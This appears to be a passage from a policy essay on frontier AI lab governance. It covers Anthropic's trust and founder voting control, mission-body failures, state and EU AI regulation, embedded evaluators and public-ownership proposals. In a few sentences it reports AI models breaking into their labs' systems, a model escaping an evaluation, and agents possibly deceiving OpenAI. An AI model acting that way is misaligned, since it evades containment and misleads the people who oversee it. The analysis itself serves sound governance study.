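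Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires an independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance. It exempts "controlled" companies, and Anthropic counts as one because the trust can elect a majority of its board. According to The Standard, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

### The founders' 50.1%

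In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to give the founders control of most votes. This took effect when Anthropic listed on 19 November. A company owned by seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Holders of the ordinary Class A shares, including the public, split the other 49.9%.

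The founders use their voting majority to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so outside shareholders elect none. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes, although Libnanews reports that some decisions need more than four. If the founders cannot agree, the company through which they vote generally splits its votes in the same proportion as the Class A holders. A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still take part in deciding how the votes are cast.

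The public bought the shares anyway. Founder control has become common in technology, and Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares in such companies have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The most promising founders are probably the ones who can insist on keeping control, so this does not show that limiting shareholders' power makes companies perform better.

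The founders also have a say over mergers, which normally need a vote of shareholders as well as the board's approval. The prospectus warns that the arrangement could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The powers at the two labs are now these:

| Power | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's founders |
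|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors | All | Four of seven | The other three |
| Block a merger or sale | Yes, by veto | Through the directors it elects | Yes, if shareholders have to vote |
| Halt a release | Yes, through its safety committee | Through the directors it elects | Only as executives or directors |
| Limit investment | Mainly through the directors it appoints | Through the directors it elects | Only as executives or directors |

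### Who can still end the trust?

Morley and colleagues explain that, before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against the trustees. The required majority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. According to Fried and Reiter, stockholders could in principle also use this power to end the trust and remove the directors it had elected.

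This power was apparently in the trust's own terms, which Anthropic had not published, and not in the company's charter. loops found that under the charter as of October 2026, converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock.

The listing changed who can overrule the trust. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now do so together. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which give them votes on only a few matters and no financial rights. They receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

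Outside investors can probably no longer end the trust on their own. They hold at most 49.9% of the votes when all shareholders vote together, short of even a simple majority. They could do so only if the rules gave them a separate vote, or if the founders failed to agree and the founders' votes followed the public's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says only that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, and The Standard reports that the company has planned for the possibility that the trust's special stock disappears. Shareholders can therefore very likely still end the trust, but the outcome now depends mainly on the founders and staff.

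This closes one loophole. Under the old rule, a hostile investor could in theory have bought enough shares to remove the trustees, then cut safety spending and sold at a profit. But the change opens another loophole, because the trust's directors supervise the company's executives, and two of those executives are among the seven founders. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, he and his sister would need two more founders to control the 50.1%. They would then need the employees' support, which Altman got at OpenAI within days of his dismissal.

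The founders' power will eventually end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares lapse. The trust's share does not expire, so the trust would then elect most of the board without the founders having power over it, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. That could be decades away, or long after the most important decisions have been made.

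### Ben & Jerry's risk

Critics usually worry that a mission body will do too little, because its members gain nothing by resisting founders, investors and staff who hold shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they use the example of an ice-cream company to argue that a mission body may also do too much.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let a group of independent directors, who chose their own successors, overrule it to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents organised boycotts, several American states sold their Unilever shares, an activist investor got involved, and the directors and Unilever sued each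 other. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and its market value fell by more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

The directors had wanted the sales to stop, but in 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli company everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger of an outcome like this, which both harms investors and defeats the mission. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman's dismissal in 2023 nearly wiped out the investors. Some of the researchers reported to care most about safety later left to found competing companies, and Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

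The paper's two cases support its argument less firmly than it suggests, though it is right that good intentions do not make a mission body competent. Unilever had other troubles in those years, including a failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from ice cream. And if the review of Altman's dismissal was right about the motive, OpenAI's board was trying to replace a chief executive it did not trust, as any board might. It handled this badly, but that is a different failing from caring too much about safety.

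Two breakdowns are also too few to estimate precisely how often to expect one. Ben & Jerry's had its independent directors for 25 years under Unilever, and OpenAI has combined a controlling non-profit with outside investors for nearly eight. Two breakdowns in about 33 years is a rate of 6% a year, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to above 20%.

Denmark has longer experience with a similar arrangement. A foundation there controls the drug company Novo Nordisk with about three-quarters of the votes but little more than a quarter of the capital, so it too can overrule other investors. In 2025 the foundation forced out the chairman and most of the independent directors because it thought they were responding too slowly to the company's commercial problems. Such a body can therefore push a company towards profit as well as away from it. But the Novo Nordisk foundation depends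 on the company's dividends. The OpenAI Foundation may one day depend on OpenAI's in the same way, while Anthropic's trust has no such interest.

### If investors can remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's design, as it stood before the listing, was the better one because investors could remove the trustees, a power they call a "kill switch". They expected it to discourage the trust from doing too much, and to let investors replace the trustees if the trust did so anyway. They also expected any company that set up a mission body in future to copy the kill switch.

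*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch, treats the same feature as the main reason to doubt that the trust offers much protection. Anthropic presents the trust as a means of putting safety before profit, but the company's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

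"Powerless" goes too far, since a large majority is hard to assemble, and investors have to care enough to try. Suppose a decision by the mission body costs shareholders an amount c, and removing the body would cost them k in time, legal fees and bad publicity. They will put up with the decision as long as

c < k.

In the earlier example, one more safety test cost the lab's shareholders $2.6 billion on average, which is 0.13% of the value of a $2 trillion company. Investors would be very unlikely to dismiss a former chairman of the Federal Reserve over a loss that small. But if the body shelved the company's main product for a year and the company's value fell by 10%, or $200 billion, investors who could remove the body would have a very strong reason to do so. A removable body can therefore enforce only small sacrifices, and withholding the most dangerous models may well cost the most.

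The threat of removal discourages trustees from justified restraint as much as from foolish restraint. Investors see the revenue lost to a delay immediately, but if the delay prevents a disaster, nobody can prove it afterwards.

Giving the founders the power to overrule the trust changes this calculation. Each of them holds about 240 million shares, worth some $27 billion at the first-day opening price, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. A $200 billion fall in its value would cost them about $20 billion. If they keep their promises to donate 80% of their shares, they personally lose about $4 billion of that, or less than $600 million each, which is still a lot of money but far less than outside investors would lose. If the founders overrule the trust, they are more likely to do so because they think it is wrong than to protect their wealth. That is somewhat reassuring if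 you trust their judgment, but it doesn't provide a check on it.

OpenAI's investors had no kill switch, so its old board could in theory impose any cost on them. The staff overturned the board's decision anyway. Every mission body faces this limit because a lab's value depends on people who can resign. For them, k is the trouble of changing jobs, which is very small for a leading AI researcher. Fried and Reiter's distinction between guardians whom investors can remove and those whom they cannot is therefore less sharp in practice than in law.

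A rule could separate the power to remove trustees from the power to reverse their decisions. For example, investors might have the right to replace the trustees, but any model the trustees had held back would stay off the market for another six months. Investors could then remove trustees who had lost their judgment, and others would still have time to examine the trustees' warning in case it was justified. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have such a rule.

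### Legal form or competition?

Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find out whether a company's structure affects what it does. She chose the three because their legal forms differ and because OpenAI's has changed over time. She describes the three structures, examines how the companies have behaved under them, and considers ways to enforce their missions.

All three claim to serve humanity and accept that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives. She concludes that financial interests eventually prevail at all of them, whatever their corporate structure.

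OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses of its models in January 2024, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause without adequate safeguards a year later. Google had refused the kind of arrangement that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted. The founders of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control over their most powerful AI, but the talks failed in 2021.

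The comparison is sensible because the three companies sell similar products to similar customers at the same time. If they face the same competition and act alike despite their different structures, the structures have probably made little difference. But whether they act alike depends on which decisions are examined. Companies announce when they end a promise but may never disclose an extra month of testing, so the public record overrepresents decisions that put profit first.

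The pauses of 2026 do not settle whether mission bodies make labs more cautious, either. The two labs with mission bodies held back some of their work while Google kept releasing models, but both had just had break-ins by their own models, which would give any company a reason to stop. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg answers to no mission body, also delayed a model.

Comparing OpenAI before and after its changes of form holds the company constant, but it does not isolate the effect of structure. Competition grew over the same period, and OpenAI changed its form partly to raise more money. If a company alters its structure whenever the structure gets in the way of raising capital, its later behaviour cannot show what the original structure would have achieved.

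In the 2023 crisis, the legal form worked as its designers intended until the staff threatened to leave, and competition for their skills made the threat credible. A mission body would therefore be stronger in an industry where engineers had fewer other employers to choose from, or where all those employers faced the same restrictions.

The most informative evidence would be a mission body stopping a release that managers wanted, while the model still looked safe and rivals were selling theirs. Neither lab has a public example of this. Private examples might exist, since the directors of Ben & Jerry's argued with Unilever for two decades before customers heard about it.

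## Limits imposed from outside the firm

A government doesn't depend on a lab's investors or engineers, so it can hold back a model when a mission body could not. But officials know less about the model than the people who built it. This matters more when they decide whether to refuse a release than when they read a lab's report, because that decision takes far more knowledge.

### From disclosure to ceilings

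Outside limits differ in how much autonomy they take from the firm. The mildest is a duty to disclose, which makes the firm publish certain information, as food companies must list ingredients, but leaves every decision to the firm. A duty to follow a procedure governs how the firm reaches a decision but not what it decides. For example, a restaurant may have to record its fridge temperatures, and a lab may have to test a model for certain dangers. An independent audit has an outsider check that the firm has done what it should, as accountants check a listed company's books.

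Officials with the power to stop or withdraw a product can overrule the firm, but they need a reason first. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two of the aircraft crashed. If the law requires prior permission, as it does for new medicines in most countries, the firm has to wait until an official agrees. A ceiling on scale limits how much firms may do, however carefully they do it. Fishing quotas work this way, and so would a ban on training runs above a certain amount of computing.

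### What the current rules require

| Measure | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU; stricter duties generally start at 10^25 training operations | Document the model; for the largest models, also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Release, including withdrawal afterwards |
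| California SB 813 (criteria due by January 2028) | Auditors who want a state designation | Show expertise and independence; report every year | Loss of the designation | None of the labs' decisions |
| California AB 1405 (from January 2029) | Anyone selling certain AI audits | Register and stay independent of the client | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general | None of the labs' decisions |
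| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Mainly labs with revenue above $500 million and models above 10^26 training operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, report tests and incidents, hire an auditor every year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Release and internal use, through procedures and reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in Illinois | As in Illinois, without the audit | As in Illinois | As in Illinois |
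| White House Accord (September 2026) | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator, a board committee | None | Training and release, if the companies keep their word |

None of these measures requires a lab to get permission before a release, and none limits investment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large lab to have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers names, addresses and major owners, not safety. A lab that never files one owes $1,000 a day plus its share of the cost of running the scheme. New York has almost the same rule.

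New York came closer to limiting releases. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops that ban and mainly requires labs to publish and report. It also cuts the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

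Fines this small will not change a decision made for profit. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. In the earlier example, one more safety test cost the lab $2.6 billion on average, so only a larger expected fine would make the test worth paying for. Even the EU's maximum fine, about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's sales, would be too small. Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, which could cost a lab all its European revenue from that model. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so this power is little help against a model that breaks out of an evaluation. A recall also would not work once a model's weights have been published.

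Illinois and New York can also fine a lab for breaking its own safety framework. This gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but the lab writes them and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will check whether the lab has met the law's requirements, including following its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough, so a lab that promises little will find it easier to pass.

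The reporting rules also have a gap. In both states, labs must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most kinds of incident count only if someone is killed or injured, or if a catastrophe causes more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage and caused no reported injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

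California's two new laws regulate auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit before developing or deploying a model. A lab that has been audited can use the audit as evidence if somebody sues it over harm, but the court need not treat it as decisive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the companion law, which bans unregistered people from selling certain AI audits starting in 2029. The labs' own duties in California, including publishing safety frameworks, come from an earlier law, SB 53.

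The White House Accord commits the labs to more than California's audit laws do, but nobody can enforce it. It provides for no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In June, Trump had ordered a scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release. It would be the closest thing to prior permission in the United States, except that it is also voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains.

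### Evaluators inside the labs

The accord's outside evaluators resemble the embedded evaluators whom Amodei and Altman had promised earlier in September to admit to their companies. Embedded evaluators have roughly an employee's access and can watch training, question staff and find out why the lab made a decision, whereas ordinary outside testers usually see only a finished model for a short time.

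Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture to embed in its lab, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedding anyone who does other significant business with the lab. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits, which would use their own money to take part.

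In mid-October, Anthropic gave company computers and office space to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

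In October, while still finalising its contracts, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator learns much less if staff are afraid to talk.

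Anthropic compared METR's role with that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order the bank to change. METR can only publish what it finds. It also has very few people for the job. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

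There is good evidence from another industry that it matters who appoints and pays the inspector. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For about half the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Those under the new system reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

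The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Remeasuring smoke is also easier than checking a judgment about an AI model. Still, the experiment is a warning for Illinois, where the lab will choose and pay the auditor. The law forbids making the fee depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract may still feel pressure to favor the lab.

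### Who has to prove it

Drug regulation shows why it matters who carries the burden of proof. From 1938, an American company had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but the application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States.

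In 1962, Congress began requiring drug companies to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe. It also barred them from selling the drug until the FDA approves it. Before then, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object.

For AI models, who bears the burden of proof could decide every case. In the earlier example, a release was worthwhile for society if the chance of disaster was below 0.6%. To show this from its record at 95% confidence, a lab would need about 500 comparable releases without a disaster, since 0.994^500 is about 0.05. No lab will ever have such a record, so a regulator that required one would never approve a release. But if the regulator had to prove that the chance was above 0.6%, it could hardly stop a release before the first disaster.

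Drug trials can measure risk because each patient risks mainly their own health. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. If a few do, the harm is terrible but limited, and the company has learned about the danger. Nobody can run such a trial to estimate the risk of a global disaster. A licence for AI would have to rest on a reasoned case that the model cannot carry out certain attacks, or that its safeguards hold against skilled people paid to break them. A regulator can look for gaps in that case, but it cannot check the conclusion against a long record. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, among the reasons why drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly.

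Delay also harms people. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that American patients had lost more from missing useful drugs since the 1962 drug law than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. The number of new drugs a year had fallen by more than half. However, the decline began before the law, and other countries also saw a decline, so regulation explains only part of it.

The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in ten months, whereas Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. A licensing system for AI would therefore have to work much faster than the FDA, cover whole families of models, or approve something other than the model.

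### Regulating the company

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give another reason to look beyond the model. Its abilities can grow after release even if the model itself doesn't change. Users can give it more computing time for each answer, connect it to better tools or combine it with data the lab never had. One technique for using more computing on each answer allowed a small Qwen model to perform as well as larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Anthropic's coding tool. A regulator that approved a model on its release day would not have assessed such later improvements.

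Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want several kinds of regulation to complement tests of each model. One is "entity governance", or regulating the organisation that provides the models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a fuller case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would choose which companies to cover based on features such as their spending on AI research, instead of the computing power used for a particular model.

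A company-level regulator would ask who can stop a training run, how well the lab protects its weights, what it does with unreleased models and whether staff can report a problem safely. It would not need to approve every release, just as a bank supervisor does not approve every loan. New York already does a little of this by requiring large labs to report every three months on any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to an office within the state's financial regulator.

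Bank regulation also limits scale. If a bank must hold capital equal to 10% of its loans, $10 billion of capital supports at most $100 billion of lending. A comparable rule for AI might require a lab to hold enough cash to pay its computing bills through a six-month pause before it signs another long contract. Anthropic could meet that requirement today, because it holds nearly four times the roughly $35 billion it owes for six months. From late 2027 it would need more than $50 billion. Such a rule would constrain a lab when it decides to invest, before the bills create pressure to release models. It would not make any model safer by itself, and a well-run company with plenty of cash can still misjudge its models.

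### Objections

Regulators know less than labs, and the gap is widest for new models, where their judgment matters most. Requiring labs to supply the evidence helps, because regulators then have to find weaknesses in the lab's case instead of building their own. The state can also compel labs to hand over documents and can hire their former employees. But labs pay far better than governments, which makes qualified reviewers hard to hire, and a reviewer who cannot follow the technical argument will approve everything or refuse everything.

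Hiring from the industry also makes regulatory capture more likely. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often end up controlling the agencies meant to regulate them, because each company has a lot at stake while each member of the public has little. A captured regulator can be worse than none if its approval protects companies from other consequences. An early draft of SB 813 would have given companies immunity from civil claims over harm from AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). A certifier that depended on developers for business would have had a strong reason to be lenient. The final law dropped the immunity. The risk of capture is a good argument against such privileges and for publishing regulators' decisions, but a weak one for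 leaving everything to the labs, which already have complete control over their own reviews.

Rules can also protect large companies from competition, since a lab with billions in revenue can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a new competitor can. The $500 million revenue threshold in New York and Illinois mostly avoids this problem. Licensing would make it harder to avoid, because small companies can also build dangerous models and would need licenses too. The state could pay for their reviews, but they would still spend months waiting for approval.

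The objection that labs will relocate is weaker when rules apply to sales. A Swiss drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, and a lab that wants European customers must follow the EU's rules even if it trains its model in Texas. A ceiling on training is much easier to avoid, because a lab can use data centres wherever the law allows. It would need the kind of international agreement that the labs have asked for on the pace of AI development.

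### Would a regulator decide better?

Suppose a regulator has exactly the same evidence as the lab. In the earlier example, a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, so releasing it does $250 billion of expected harm. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, society should want the release as long as

30 > 250p,

which means that p must be below 12%. The lab gains $10 billion and can lose only $400 billion, so it releases the model whenever p is below 50%. A regulator who gets all the blame for disasters but little credit for benefits might count only a tenth of those benefits. It would then refuse any model with p above 1.2%.

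The lab and this regulator err in opposite directions. The regulator's refusal costs society $17.5 billion if p is 5%, and the lab's release costs society $45 billion if p is 30%. The cautious regulator therefore does less damage overall unless cases like the 5% model are more than about two and a half times as common as cases like the 30% model, and nobody knows whether they are.

Drug regulators have faced pressure both to refuse drugs and to approve them. President Kennedy gave the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey a medal for holding back thalidomide, while patients who die waiting for a drug seldom become known by name. But in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA had approved just before its review deadlines had more safety problems later. An AI regulator serving under a president who calls fear of AI a hoax might also be too lenient. Its incentives would differ from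 the lab's, but they would improve decisions only if the law protected the regulator's staff from dismissal and held them accountable for needless refusals as well as disasters.

A single regulator would also impose its mistakes on every lab at once, but it could detect shared faults that no lab could identify alone. Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance per year of a certain kind of near miss through bad luck. A lab that has one may reasonably dismiss it. If the incidents are independent, the chance that all five labs have one in the same year through bad luck is one in 100,000, so a fault in the methods they share is the more likely explanation. A regulator that received all five reports could see this and tell the labs to stop. The current incident rules in New York and Illinois would exclude most such near misses.

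## Public and social ownership of labs

Regulators often have to restrain private labs against their owners' interests. Public ownership could reduce that conflict, because the people at risk would also be the owners. In 2026 an American senator proposed giving the public a half share of every large AI company, and two writers proposed nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they failed.

Proposals for public or social ownership tend to conflate who receives a company's profits, who directs its investment and who runs it. Weisskopf (1992), in *Challenges to Market Socialism*, separated the right to a firm's income from the right to control it, and noted that different people can hold each. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built from oil revenue, while oil companies still decide where to drill. By contrast, the American government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel pays nothing,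 but the company needs the government's consent to close certain plants. A public body could also limit how much labs spend on data centres while leaving them to decide when to release a model.

### Roemer's equal owners

The American economist John Roemer wanted to keep autonomous, profit-seeking firms and change only who owned them. Lange had relied on a planning board to set prices, but Roemer left that to markets. In an early version, which Weisskopf describes, most of the firms' surplus went to the government, which distributed it as a social dividend. *A Future for Socialism* (1994) used a kind of stock market instead. Every adult would receive the same number of coupons to spend on shares in mutual funds, and the funds would use the coupons to buy shares in large firms. People would receive dividends in money but could not sell their shares for money, and the shares would return to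 the state when they died. Without these rules, poor people might soon sell their shares to rich people. Public banks would lend the firms capital and monitor their managers.

Roemer expected equal ownership to reduce "public bads" such as pollution, which harm everybody at once. Suppose a project earns its owners $10 billion and does $30 billion of harm, spread evenly over 300 million people. Someone who owns 1% of the project gains $100 million and loses $100. If all 300 million people own equal shares, each of them gains $33 and loses $100, so they should refuse the project. Roemer thought much of the difference would come through politics. A few people with $100 million each at stake will lobby hard against a rule that stops the project, and under equal ownership nobody would have that much to gain from it.

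The result holds only if ownership is very equal, since anyone with more than three times an equal share gains more than they lose. Roemer's coupons would equalise people's stakes in the economy as a whole, but not necessarily in each firm. If only a tenth of the population held funds that had invested in this company, each of them would gain $333 and still lose only $100. The result also depends on managers doing what the owners want, and an owner with $33 at stake has little reason to check that they do.

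Equal ownership works as a safeguard only if the harm also falls on the owners. If the same harm were spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people, each would lose less than $4, and 300 million equal American owners would approve the project for a profit of $33 each. They would refuse only if the total harm were more than about 27 times the profit. Equal ownership within one country is therefore a weak safeguard against harm that crosses borders, as harm from an AI disaster probably would.

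Above all, the owners must know how large the harm is. The release in the earlier example earns a lab $10 billion, brings everyone else $20 billion and may cause a $5 trillion disaster. If 300 million people own the lab equally and also share the other benefits and the harm equally, each gains $100 from the release and loses about $16,700 in a disaster. They should want the release if the chance of disaster is below 0.6%, which is also society's threshold. Equal ownership would thus align the owners' interests with society's without the charge and bounty that Pigou needed. The owners would still not know which expert's estimate of the chance of disaster is right, but none of them would stand to gain $100 million from accepting a low one.

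### Half of every large AI company

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a much more detailed plan in June 2026. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of each company. American Action Forum's critical analysis, *An End to AI Competition*, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the fund. Someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

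*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That comes to $350 billion a year. If the money came only from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive the other half. The commission could raise cash by selling shares, but under the bill, payouts must never require a sale.

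A commission of seven people would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. These directors would promote aims such as public safety and workers' welfare, even at the expense of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. They would therefore have more freedom to favour safety than the directors of a public benefit corporation.

Sanders says the commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions. The bill contains no separate veto, so this power depends on holding half the votes. Shareholders rarely vote on products, and an evenly divided board cannot order a chief executive to withhold a model he is entitled to release. A large data-centre contract normally needs approval from a majority of directors, so an even split would block it. The commission could therefore block large investments more easily than model releases.

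The bill also entitles the fund to half of every class of shares. Taken literally, this would require Anthropic to give the fund as many Class T shares as its trust holds. The fund and the trust would then have equal votes in electing four of the seven directors, and each could block the other's choices.

Whenever a lab later sold new shares, it would have to give the fund the same number free of charge. Suppose it raises an amount X by selling shares and spends it on something that adds Y to the company's value. The new investors need shares worth X, and the fund keeps half of the company, so the earlier private owners gain

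Y/2 − X,

which is positive only if Y is more than twice X. A $10 billion data centre would have to add over $20 billion to the company's value before they gained anything. If the lab borrowed the money or used its own earnings, they would gain from any project worth more than it cost. The bill would thus discourage investment that labs pay for by selling shares, whether or not the investment was wasteful or dangerous. Google would have a different problem. It would have to separate its AI business from the rest of the company within 90 days, so its advertising profits could no longer pay for data centres.

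With half of every large lab, the commission would be well placed to compare their investment plans, as Dobb wanted. But the bill forbids it to cast votes that coordinate competitors' conduct or have that effect. A commission that voted for the same six-month delay at OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore violate the bill, even though Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, since the fund's directors would have the same goals at every company.

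The bill had a single sponsor when it went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If neither chamber acts, the bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The broader idea of a public fund has more support. The bill quotes OpenAI's proposal for a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic's for one that would also "shape the sector's behavior", though neither quotation commits a lab to giving up half its shares.

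Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* notes that President Trump has also floated federal stakes in AI companies. By American Action Forum's count, his administration already has stakes in more than a dozen companies, on widely varying terms. In 2025 the government took about 10% of Intel's shares without a board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in a lab would bring the public money but almost no control over the lab. A golden share like the one at U.S. Steel could let the president block a release or a data centre, but it wouldn't bring in any money for the public.

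### Trusts, national labs and a joint laboratory

An August 2026 article in Jacobin expresses doubt that a large government stake would produce good results when the very rich have so much political power. It recommends purpose trusts, which hold property for a stated aim rather than for named people. The owners of the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares to such a trust in 2022. Several trusts could own AI companies for different public purposes, so that no single view of what AI is for would prevail.

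A trust that owned a lab outright could withhold a model or turn down a data centre, and no shareholder could object to the lost profit. It would have far more direct power than Anthropic's trust. Each trust would still make its own investment decisions without knowing what the others planned. Trusts might also race each other, since one devoted to curing cancer, for example, would have a strong reason to want the best model first. None of the five main labs is owned this way, and a trust would have to buy out their owners or persuade them to give the shares away.

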